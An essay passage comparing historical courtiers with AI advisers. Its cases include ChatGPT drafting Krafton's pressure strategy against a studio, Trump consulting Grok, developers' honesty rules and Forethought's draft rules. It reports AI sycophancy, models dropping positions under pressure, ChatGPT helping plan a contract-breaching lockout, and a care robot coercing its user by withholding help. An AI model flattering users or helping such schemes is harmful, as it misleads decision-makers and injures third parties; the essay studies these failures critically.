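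At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal over the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT wrote a strategy for a "No-Deal" scenario. It advised Krafton to present the dispute as a defence of quality and the fans' trust, and to lock down the studio's access to its code and to Steam, the online shop where it sold its games. It also advised Krafton to prepare legal arguments, log all communications, have replacements ready for people who resigned, and combine threats with incentives so that moderates in the studio would push for a compromise.

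Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. It took control of the Steam page, and its legal department sent the founders a letter of demands. It also posted a message to "12 million fellow Subnauts" that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to return to the game. When talks stalled, Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three men. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

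Will ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had broken the contract and that its later justifications for the dismissals were pretexts. She reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio, including over when to release the game. She did not reinstate the founders, who had held only limited roles before their dismissal. She extended the earnout period by the length of Gill's absence, 258 days according to Troutman's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026). She left damages for a later stage of the case.

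ChatGPT gave Kim a frank answer about the contract, but this did not keep him from a foolish plan. He stopped asking whether he could escape the payment and asked how to pressure the people he owed it to, and ChatGPT answered that too. The summary Will quotes includes advice to seek outside consultation, but no warning that locking the studio out might itself break the contract.

Kim might have done something similar without ChatGPT, since he was considering dismissals before he consulted it and his staff carried out the plan. But the chatbot gave him a detailed strategy within days of Park's warning, and he did not have to persuade a colleague to write it. A colleague might have objected, although the staff's compliance makes that less likely.

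The public knows about these exchanges because the other side could demand Krafton's records. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that an executive's own use of AI may not be privileged (protected from disclosure as confidential legal advice) if it doesn't involve a lawyer's advice. Bacon worried that counsellors would reveal a king's affairs, and executives now have a similar reason to be careful about what they tell a chatbot.

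### Ministers, generals and a president

Some officials openly consult AI. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he did not give them sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a Swedish professor of AI, objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," and warned that relying on AI for simple things could make people overconfident in it. But asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution against sycophancy, if Kristersson did it regularly.

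*New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. The first question is about policy, but the others are closer to what a minister might ask an assistant or look up in an encyclopedia.

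Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become close. He said he was exploring how AI could help him make decisions that affected his soldiers' readiness. US State Department staff use an internal chatbot, StateChat, for work such as drafting, summarising and translating. None of these examples shows that a chatbot changed an important decision.

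A report about President Trump is more serious and harder to confirm. According to TIME (2026), Elon Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025, and Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official present said that Grok called Maduro repressive and deeply unpopular and said many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the next month. People did celebrate, and officials said that Trump thought afterward that Grok was ingenious. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the main passage of the TIME report.

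The account of what Grok told Trump comes from one unnamed official, and the passage does not show that Grok's answer influenced his decision. Nor does it support the claim in *Democrats Trying to Get Hold of Trump's Grok Conversations* (Wilkins, 2026) that Grok had "evidently convinced" Trump that he would be hailed as a hero.

Maduro was unpopular and people did celebrate, so Grok's answer was not obviously flattery. But Trump had asked only how the public would react. A fuller answer would have discussed who would govern Venezuela afterwards and how many people might die in the raid. Venezuela's interior minister later said 100 people had died. Even an accurate adviser can reassure a leader who asks only about the things likely to go well. The celebrations made Trump think better of Grok, although many people who followed Venezuelan politics could have made the same prediction.

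In late October, two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that Trump preserve his conversations with chatbots (Cortellessa and Popli, 2026). They argue in their letter that a president's official prompts and the answers to them belong to the United States and must be kept for posterity (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House preserves all required records. Raskin and Garcia are Trump's opponents, wrote shortly before an election and relied on press reports, so their letter adds no independent evidence about the meeting.

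Raskin and Garcia raise a reasonable question about whose adviser Grok is. Musk controls Grok and has large business interests in China, which was one of Maduro's closest allies. In 2025 he had Grok altered to make it less "politically correct", and it then praised Hitler. An owner can therefore change an AI adviser's opinions quickly, and most changes would be much harder to notice than that one. Raskin and Garcia do not show that Musk influenced what Grok told Trump about Venezuela, and Grok's answer did nothing to protect Maduro.

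They also cite a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. During the preparations, officials discovered that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. If the account is right, the chatbot's mistake was dangerous because it reached commanders as an intelligence report. A commander who had asked the chatbot himself would at least have known the source of the claim.

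### Returning a leader's assumptions

Yarhi-Milo is a political scientist who has studied how leaders judge their adversaries' intentions. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), she warns that AI may amplify a leader's biases by repeating his own assumptions to him "with the authority of objective analysis".

An AI can make a president more confident in his own view without praising him. Suppose he asks how best to show strength to a rival who is bluffing. An AI that simply answers will assume the rival is bluffing, and may give him ten well-organised pages that depend on that assumption. He could then mistake the quality of the analysis for evidence that he was right about the rival.

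Suppose the president is 60 per cent sure that his rival is bluffing. If an independent analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with him, he should become about 86 per cent sure. If the AI has only repeated his assumption, he should still be 60 per cent sure. A president who mistakes the AI for an independent analyst will be far too confident and may go ahead with a threat he would otherwise have thought too risky.

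The best evidence against this argument is the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which even a sycophantic chatbot, on average, moved people away from their first leanings. If presidents respond the same way, AI advice would weaken their biases.

The result may not apply to a president, however. The volunteers made small decisions on which most had no strong views, and they had no staff telling them they were right. A president has won office by trusting his own judgement, often when others doubted him. He also has real enemies, which gives him some reason to suspect that people who disagree with him are working for someone else. He might distrust a chatbot less than a rival's ally, or he might decide that its developer is also an enemy.

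The experiment and Yarhi-Milo's argument also concern different mistakes. A chatbot can give someone new facts about a decision he has described fairly, but it cannot easily correct a president's false assumption about a foreign leader if its only evidence is what the president has told it. No study has yet compared presidents' decisions with and without AI, so her warning remains a plausible conjecture.

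DiNapoli (2026) goes further in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*. He predicts an AI model built around the Oval Office and argues that it could change how presidents make decisions, what records they leave and the constitutional limits on their power. Trump's reported session with Grok involved only a commercial chatbot that its owner had brought to his attention.

### What developers ask of their models

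Developers have written rules for how their models should disagree with people. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people apply to themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as praising an unwelcome present. It should avoid flattery and empty validation, and point out things that people may not want to hear. Anthropic wants it to be tactful without being dishonest, which the constitution calls being "diplomatically honest".

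The constitution also compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who gives an honest opinion and says when a plan seems mistaken but respects the decision of the person they work for. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds seriously wrong. Anthropic tells it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, a model should not change its position merely to agree with the user, or let the wording of a question alter the facts in its answer. When someone asks for criticism of their work, the model should test the ideas instead of simply praising them. It may point out that a request seems to conflict with the user's larger goals, but the user decides what to do.

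These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but tests of sycophancy show that models often fall short. The rules also may not cover every model a government uses. Anthropic's constitution applies to the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use, but the company also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. A government that commissioned its own AI adviser could ask for different rules.

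Both companies' rules would plainly forbid a model from telling Kim that his contract was easy to get out of, but they are less clear about how far the model should question his wish to get out of it.

### Forethought's draft rules for advisers

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) tries to fill this gap. It is an exploratory note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very capable AI. The note describes several imaginary people asking for advice, sets out the answers its author hoped for, and compares them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

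In one scenario, the chief executive of an AI company says his safety team cannot rule out that the company's newest model is deceiving people. The team wants to pause development, but two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and do not seem to be pausing. The author called the models' answers "fairly bad". They mostly analysed the competition in detail and told the executive what to do, but rarely addressed whether he was making the decision in the right way or what might be biasing him.

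In the author's preferred answer, the AI suggests options between pausing and carrying on, such as a 90-day pause with clear conditions for resuming. The executive could also ask the other companies' leaders whether the rumours are true. The AI points out that his belief in his own company's better safety culture is flattering and hard to verify. It asks what evidence would make him stop, because without a set standard he may find a reason to continue whatever happens. It also asks whether the board and outside auditors should be involved.

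Another user works for a senator and must recommend two or three health bills from a list of about a dozen. The senator wants bills that can pass and will please voters at home. The author thinks the AI should answer on those terms, then separately mention a pandemic preparedness bill that does badly on both but could matter enormously. A couple of the models mentioned the bill's importance, but only in passing. The AI should not pretend the bill is popular to win the senator's support, because that would be manipulation even if the bill is good.

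In the third scenario, a senior executive at OpenAI is about to divide computing power among several teams. AI does most of the company's thinking, so the decision is like deciding how many people each team can employ. The models went straight to the details of the teams' plans. In the author's version, the AI first asks whether the executive should settle something so important in a meeting where everyone lobbies him. When he says he has no time for a longer process, it recommends more computing power for the alignment team and admits that it is thinking partly of the benefit to society.

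The executive dismisses the alignment team's worries as "sci-fi nonsense" and asks for a way to justify giving the team very little. The AI disagrees once, explains that many experts take the risks seriously, and then helps him write an honest explanation. In a fourth scenario, with much lower stakes, a product manager is tired of his job. The author thought the models handled this one reasonably well.

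The author used these cases to draft text that a developer could add to its own rules. Under this draft, if a decision is unusually important, the AI may ask whether the user should make it so quickly, alone, or with so little information. It may raise an ethical consideration the user has missed, if it does so openly. It should state its disagreement directly, give a reason and move on. It should then usually help, because the decision belongs to the user, unless helping would break its rules against causing harm.

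Forethought calls these conclusions very tentative. One author spent a couple of days on the note, wrote the questions and the preferred answers, and judged the models' replies against them. Two of the scenarios reflect the author's concern with AI safety, and someone with different priorities might find the advice about computing power partisan. Nobody measured whether the preferred answers led people to better decisions, or whether a busy executive would keep reading them. All three companies have released newer models since April.

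Under the draft, the AI should hold back if it expects the user to find a point preachy or irrelevant, so a leader who dislikes criticism may hear less of it than one who welcomes it. This weakness matters particularly when the user is powerful. The draft partly guards against it by making the AI readier to speak when the stakes are high, and by having it consider whether the user would thank it "either now or in hindsight". The second test resembles Seneca's, but an AI can't know any better than a courtier what a ruler will think later.

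Under these rules, an AI advising Kim would probably have asked whether his anger about the contract was affecting his judgement, and whether lawyers should review the plan before anyone acted on it. It would have told him it disagreed with locking the studio out. If he insisted, what it did next would have depended on whether the developer's rules against harm covered helping a company break a contract, which the draft leaves open.

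## Which lessons about courtiers apply to AI advisers

A courtier usually flattered a king because he hoped for a reward or feared losing his place, whereas an AI model flatters people because of how its developer trained it. Old advice about how flatterers behave therefore applies to AI much better than old advice about managing their fears and ambitions.

### Comparing courtiers with AI advisers

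Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that language models are "complacent" rather than sycophantic because they have no purposes. The Greek *sykophantes* was a malicious accuser, and the word came to mean a flatterer only in modern English, but it always referred to a person with a purpose. They argue that a developer who makes a model agreeable to keep its users could be a real sycophant. Even if they are wrong about models, a leader would learn more by asking what the developer gains from pleasing him than by looking for ambition in the AI. Plato's definition of flattery does not depend on motive, so it still applies to the AI.

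Promising not to punish an AI adviser for frankness achieves nothing, because it has no salary to lose. But its owner can retrain or replace it. Tacitus thought it took civil wars and Augustus's long reign to make the Roman nobility servile, whereas OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering in two days. A leader who controlled his own model could have engineers do the same on purpose. Aristotle's warning that frank people disappear from a tyrant's court therefore matters even more for AI. The nearest equivalent to a civil servant's secure post would be a rule barring leaders from ordering changes to the training of an AI that advises them.

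Bacon told kings not to show which way they leaned. This is harder for a president whose AI adviser has read his speeches and years of his messages. But he can have an aide put the question to a fresh copy of the model that has seen none of his messages, or he can ask two copies, pretending to hold one opinion with the first and the opposite opinion with the second. Kings couldn't run either test on a courtier, who would remember earlier conversations.

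Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that human flatterers often take the initiative, while chatbots mostly wait for a user to state a view and then agree with it. An AI is therefore less likely than Alexander's courtier Medius to seek out rivals to slander. But it may also say nothing about a danger nobody has asked about, like the wise men in Machiavelli's third course. Du and colleagues add that models often give up a position when a user presses them. Wei Zheng kept refusing to sign Taizong's order, but a leader used to winning arguments may get an AI to change its answer in a few minutes.

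Courtiers usually flattered rulers in front of other people, where a rival could contradict them or laugh at them. People mostly consult AI alone, so a leader who wants someone to challenge the AI's advice has to show that person the conversation.

Rivals also need to think independently. If five ministers ask the same model about a war before a cabinet meeting, all five may confidently give the prime minister that model's opinion. Ministers who copy a colleague know they are doing it, but ministers who each consulted the same model in private may think they agree because the evidence is strong.

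Plutarch thought a flatterer gave himself away most clearly by driving off his patron's other friends. An AI has no obvious reason to be jealous of them and may even suggest consulting them. In Forethought's sample answer to the chief executive who is considering a pause, the AI asks him which people he respects would tell him he was making a mistake, and whether he can bring them into the decision. But an AI can displace people without slandering them, because it is available at any hour and never loses its temper. A leader should therefore notice both whether the AI tells him to call his old advisers and whether he still does.

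### Plutarch's tests in one conversation

Suppose a governor has decided to put off repairs to an old dam for a year so that she can pay voters a tax rebate before an election. Her engineers think the dam has a one in fifty chance of failing during that year, and 8,000 people live below it. She gives an AI adviser their report and her draft speech, which presents the delay as careful budgeting, and asks it to make the speech more convincing.

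A flatterer would answer: "This is a brave and responsible choice. A weaker governor would have let the engineers frighten her. I'd open with 'I will not waste your money on panic' and go straight to the rebate, so that people know who the savings are for." This gives her what she asked for, but it also calls her recklessness courage, which Plutarch considered the most harmful kind of praise.

A flatterer who imitates frankness would answer: "I'm going to be blunt, because somebody has to be. This speech isn't ready. The opening is dull, you say 'prudent' four times, and the rebate will cost 41 million, not 14 million. And don't announce it on a Friday, or reporters will think you're hiding something." All four criticisms are fair, but none is about the dam. Plutarch compares such a critic to a trainer who lets an athlete get drunk but is strict about his oil flask. This answer would do well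 on a test that counted criticisms, but it may do more harm than open flattery, because the governor could take it as proof that her adviser never spares her.

A frank friend would answer, "I don't think you should give this speech. Your engineers say there is a one-in-fifty chance that the dam will fail before you repair it, and 8,000 people live below it. When the river rose two years ago, you moved people out early although everyone said it cost too much, and you were right. You could repair the dam now and pay the rebate in the autumn. Could you ring the chief engineer yourself before you decide? If you still want to wait, I'll help you explain the delay and the risk honestly, but I won't help you call it careful budgeting."

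In this answer, the adviser makes only one criticism, on the point that matters. Plutarch likens a friend's frankness to honey, which stings a sore place and cleans it. The adviser also follows Plutarch's advice to remind people of their own best conduct, and refers the governor to someone who knows more. The adviser leaves the decision to her and refuses only the deceptive part of the task, much as Phocion refused to be Antipater's flatterer.

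The governor can check her adviser with Plutarch's test of constancy. In a new conversation, she can say that she has decided to repair the dam at once and postpone the rebate. A flatterer will call that decision brave and responsible too. She can also describe delaying the repair as her opponent's plan. If the AI now calls the plan reckless, it praised the plan earlier only because it was hers.

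She should also test the AI with a decision she has good reason to think is sound. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which describes a way of training models to flatter less, warns that a model trained to push back may criticise users who did nothing wrong. The method has the model simulate the people a decision affects, and the simulation may reflect stereotypes. The governor could instead ask some of the people living below the dam.

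Tests that depend on sacrifice work badly on an AI. Hai Rui's coffin convinced the Jiajing emperor that Hai Rui wanted nothing for himself, but an AI risks nothing when it warns a governor that she will not like its answer. If it refuses a shameful request, the refusal is useful evidence of how its developer trained it, but not of devotion.

### Three ways to serve a principal

Each of the three answers serves the governor in some sense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. For an adviser, these amount to what the principal asks for, what she would want on reflection, and what is good for her or the public.

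Doing what a person asks can go badly wrong, as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. An AI could instead infer what people want from their behaviour, but Gabriel notes that people choose things that harm them, want to harm others, or have learned to expect too little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. Similarly, a king who rewards every compliment shows that he likes compliments, but they may not be good for him.

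An adviser who asks what the principal would want on reflection can correct mistakes that come from ignorance or haste. But Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, points out that a well-informed person who reasons perfectly about means may still have cruel aims. An adviser who serves the principal's real interests would not help her harm herself, but an act such as stealing may be in her interest and still be wrong. The adviser must therefore consider other people too, and people disagree about what they owe one another. Gabriel would look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to build the one true moral theory into a machine.

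The older authors mostly wanted advisers to serve the good of the ruler or the public. Plutarch's friend and Castiglione's courtier try to make the patron better, and Xunzi puts the Way above the ruler. Seneca comes closest to asking advisers to serve what the ruler would want on reflection, since he tells them to say what the ruler will later wish he had always heard. Han Fei's obedient minister does what the ruler asks, and so does Weber's official after raising his objections.

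Plato seems to combine what a ruler wishes for with what is good for him. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates supports his claim that tyrants have no power by pointing out that a patient who swallows unpleasant medicine wishes for health, not for the medicine. Plato took the tyrant's wishes to be for what is really good, so the tyrant's opinion of what is good for him counts for very little, even though the argument sounds like an appeal to his own wishes.

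Intent alignment requires less of an adviser than most of these authors did. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, counts an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges as aligned if it was trying to get what she wanted. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes. It must still look beyond the literal request at times, and it should decide whether to ask a question by weighing how much the matter means to her, how sure it already is of what she wants, and how annoying the question would be.

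Christiano admits that the idea of what someone wants is unclear, and an intent-aligned AI's response to the governor depends on what she wants. If she wants the speech, the AI writes it, but if she most wants nobody to drown, it objects. If she would not care about the people below the dam even after long reflection, intent alignment gives the AI no reason to object. Christiano deliberately left out the question of which aims are right, because he thought it less urgent and likely to need different techniques. So the definition may suit its purpose, but it does not describe everything a good adviser does. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* lists good moral reflection among the challenges that would remain even if developers solved the technical problem of alignment.

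Serving what a principal would want on reflection includes challenging her values when they conflict with one another or with her conduct. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) recommends that personalised AI advisers practise "co-reasoning", in which the user reasons with the AI and it confronts her with the gaps between the values she states, the values she aspires to, and what she does. The frank friend did this by reminding the governor of the rising river. The method would not work on a tyrant whose cruelty is consistent with everything else he believes, and only an adviser who cares about the tyrant's good, or about his subjects, would have a reason to keep objecting.

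Under Forethought's draft rules, an AI considers what the user asked for, what he would think in hindsight and what a person with integrity would feel bound to mention. The rules also advise holding back if he would find a point preachy, which gives weight to what he wants now. Under that advice, the governor's dislike of lectures would count against mentioning the 8,000 people, although the stakes would probably outweigh it.

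Plutarch would have treated her dislike as a reason to choose the moment and the words carefully. A developer could write the rule so that the AI considers the principal's likely annoyance when deciding how to raise a serious danger to other people, but not when deciding whether to raise it. Her wish to drop the subject deserves much more weight when the matter mainly affects her.

### Confucian machines that remonstrate

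Some philosophers and engineers have already drawn on the Chinese tradition to propose machines that object to what their users do. *The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) suggests designing robots around Confucian role ethics, in which a person's duties depend on relationships such as those between ruler and minister or between friends. Such a robot would need to represent its own role and those of the people around it, and to know what counts as benevolent in each. It would also have a duty of moral remonstration.

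They worry that a robot which fails to object may seem to approve. In experiments they cite, a robot responded to an unethical but ambiguous command by asking what the person meant. People wrongly concluded that the robot would be willing to obey, then rated the act as more permissible. If AI advisers have a similar effect, an adviser that only asked the governor how long her speech should be would make the delay seem more acceptable.

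Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* applies the duty to remonstrate with parents to robots that look after old people. It discusses Nina, an imaginary 70-year-old who has become irritable since a stroke, shouts at her daughter and has driven away two cleaners. Her robot will not help her until she says please. Draper and Sorell presented this case to focus groups, and many participants, especially older ones, thought it unacceptable for a mere robot to try to control her. Some said both that Nina could not help being rude and that correcting her would violate her autonomy, two claims that are hard to reconcile.

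Elder argues that a robot should protect the relationships that make Nina's life go well, and should not reinforce her preferences when doing so damages those relationships or her ability to act morally. She mentions the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot adapts so well to a retired jewel thief that it joins him in a robbery, as Plutarch's chameleon-like flatterer would have done.

Nina's robot does more than remonstrate, however. It punishes her by withholding unrelated help until she behaves, so by Marsilius of Padua's test it is giving commands. The frank friend refuses to help the governor with the deception but nothing else. Xunzi also limited when a son may disobey. In the Chinese Text Project's translation of *Way of the Son*, a good son disobeys when obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them or make them behave like beasts, but he has no general permission to improve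 them.

Role ethics is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a son or a minister, because a chatbot's role is not fixed. Du and colleagues observe that a user may treat the same AI as an assistant, an expert and a confidant within one conversation. A developer who wants the AI to remonstrate with users would first have to decide which of these roles it has.

### Objections to frank AI advisers

An adviser who always gets his way has become the ruler, which was the fear behind the paradox of counsel. An AI could reach that position just by being right most of the time. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill predicted that people would hand over more of their decisions as they came to trust AI advisers. An AI is still only advising if the leader understands the reasons for its advice and can reject it, but a leader who never rejects its advice may lose the ability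 to do so. She could protect that ability by writing down her own view before she asks the AI, and afterwards noting what changed her mind.

An AI's frankness may also express its maker's opinions. Wiblin told MacAskill that many people find it creepy that a model might weigh their request against its own plan to improve them. He thought they would mind even more if they disagreed with the people who had programmed it. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of conversations with older Claude models. The models usually supported values that benefit other people and resisted ones such as "moral nihilism". A developer cannot solve this problem by removing every value, because an AI without values could not say what was wrong with the governor's speech.

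Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* replies that an AI should volunteer only uncontroversial concern for others, and that companies should be open about what they have trained it to do. The AI should not, for example, look for opportunities to expand or restrict access to abortion. Under this rule, it could warn about the dam but could not volunteer Hythloday's criticism of hanging thieves. The rule is probably still worth having, because a company's model may advise dozens of governments, while an eccentric human critic influences one court. Leaders would still need people to give them unpopular advice.

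A deeper objection is that an AI cannot be a friend because it has nothing at stake. Aristotle's good friend feels affection, and Plutarch's shares danger and expense, but an AI is in no danger if the dam fails. Carneades' horse had no stake in a prince's education either, and it still corrected him. Hobbes asked only that a counsellor's interests not conflict with those of the person he advises, and people sensibly take advice from doctors who do not love them. An AI could therefore do much of what a frank friend does without being a friend. But the governor should not treat its affectionate words as evidence that it cares, and she has reason to listen more closely to an engineer whose own house is below the dam.

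Finally, most of the people who praised frank advice wanted to give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Xunzi held an advisory position in the state of Qi, and Han Fei, Erasmus and Machiavelli all hoped that a ruler would listen to them. They had a reason to exaggerate how badly rulers needed wise men. This weakens their claims about how much good an adviser can do. It casts less doubt on their descriptions of flattery, because Park and colleagues, who were not seeking posts as advisers, found a similar pattern among chief executives. Companies that sell AI advisers now have the same reason to exaggerate, which a leader should remember when one of them tells her that she needs a frank AI.
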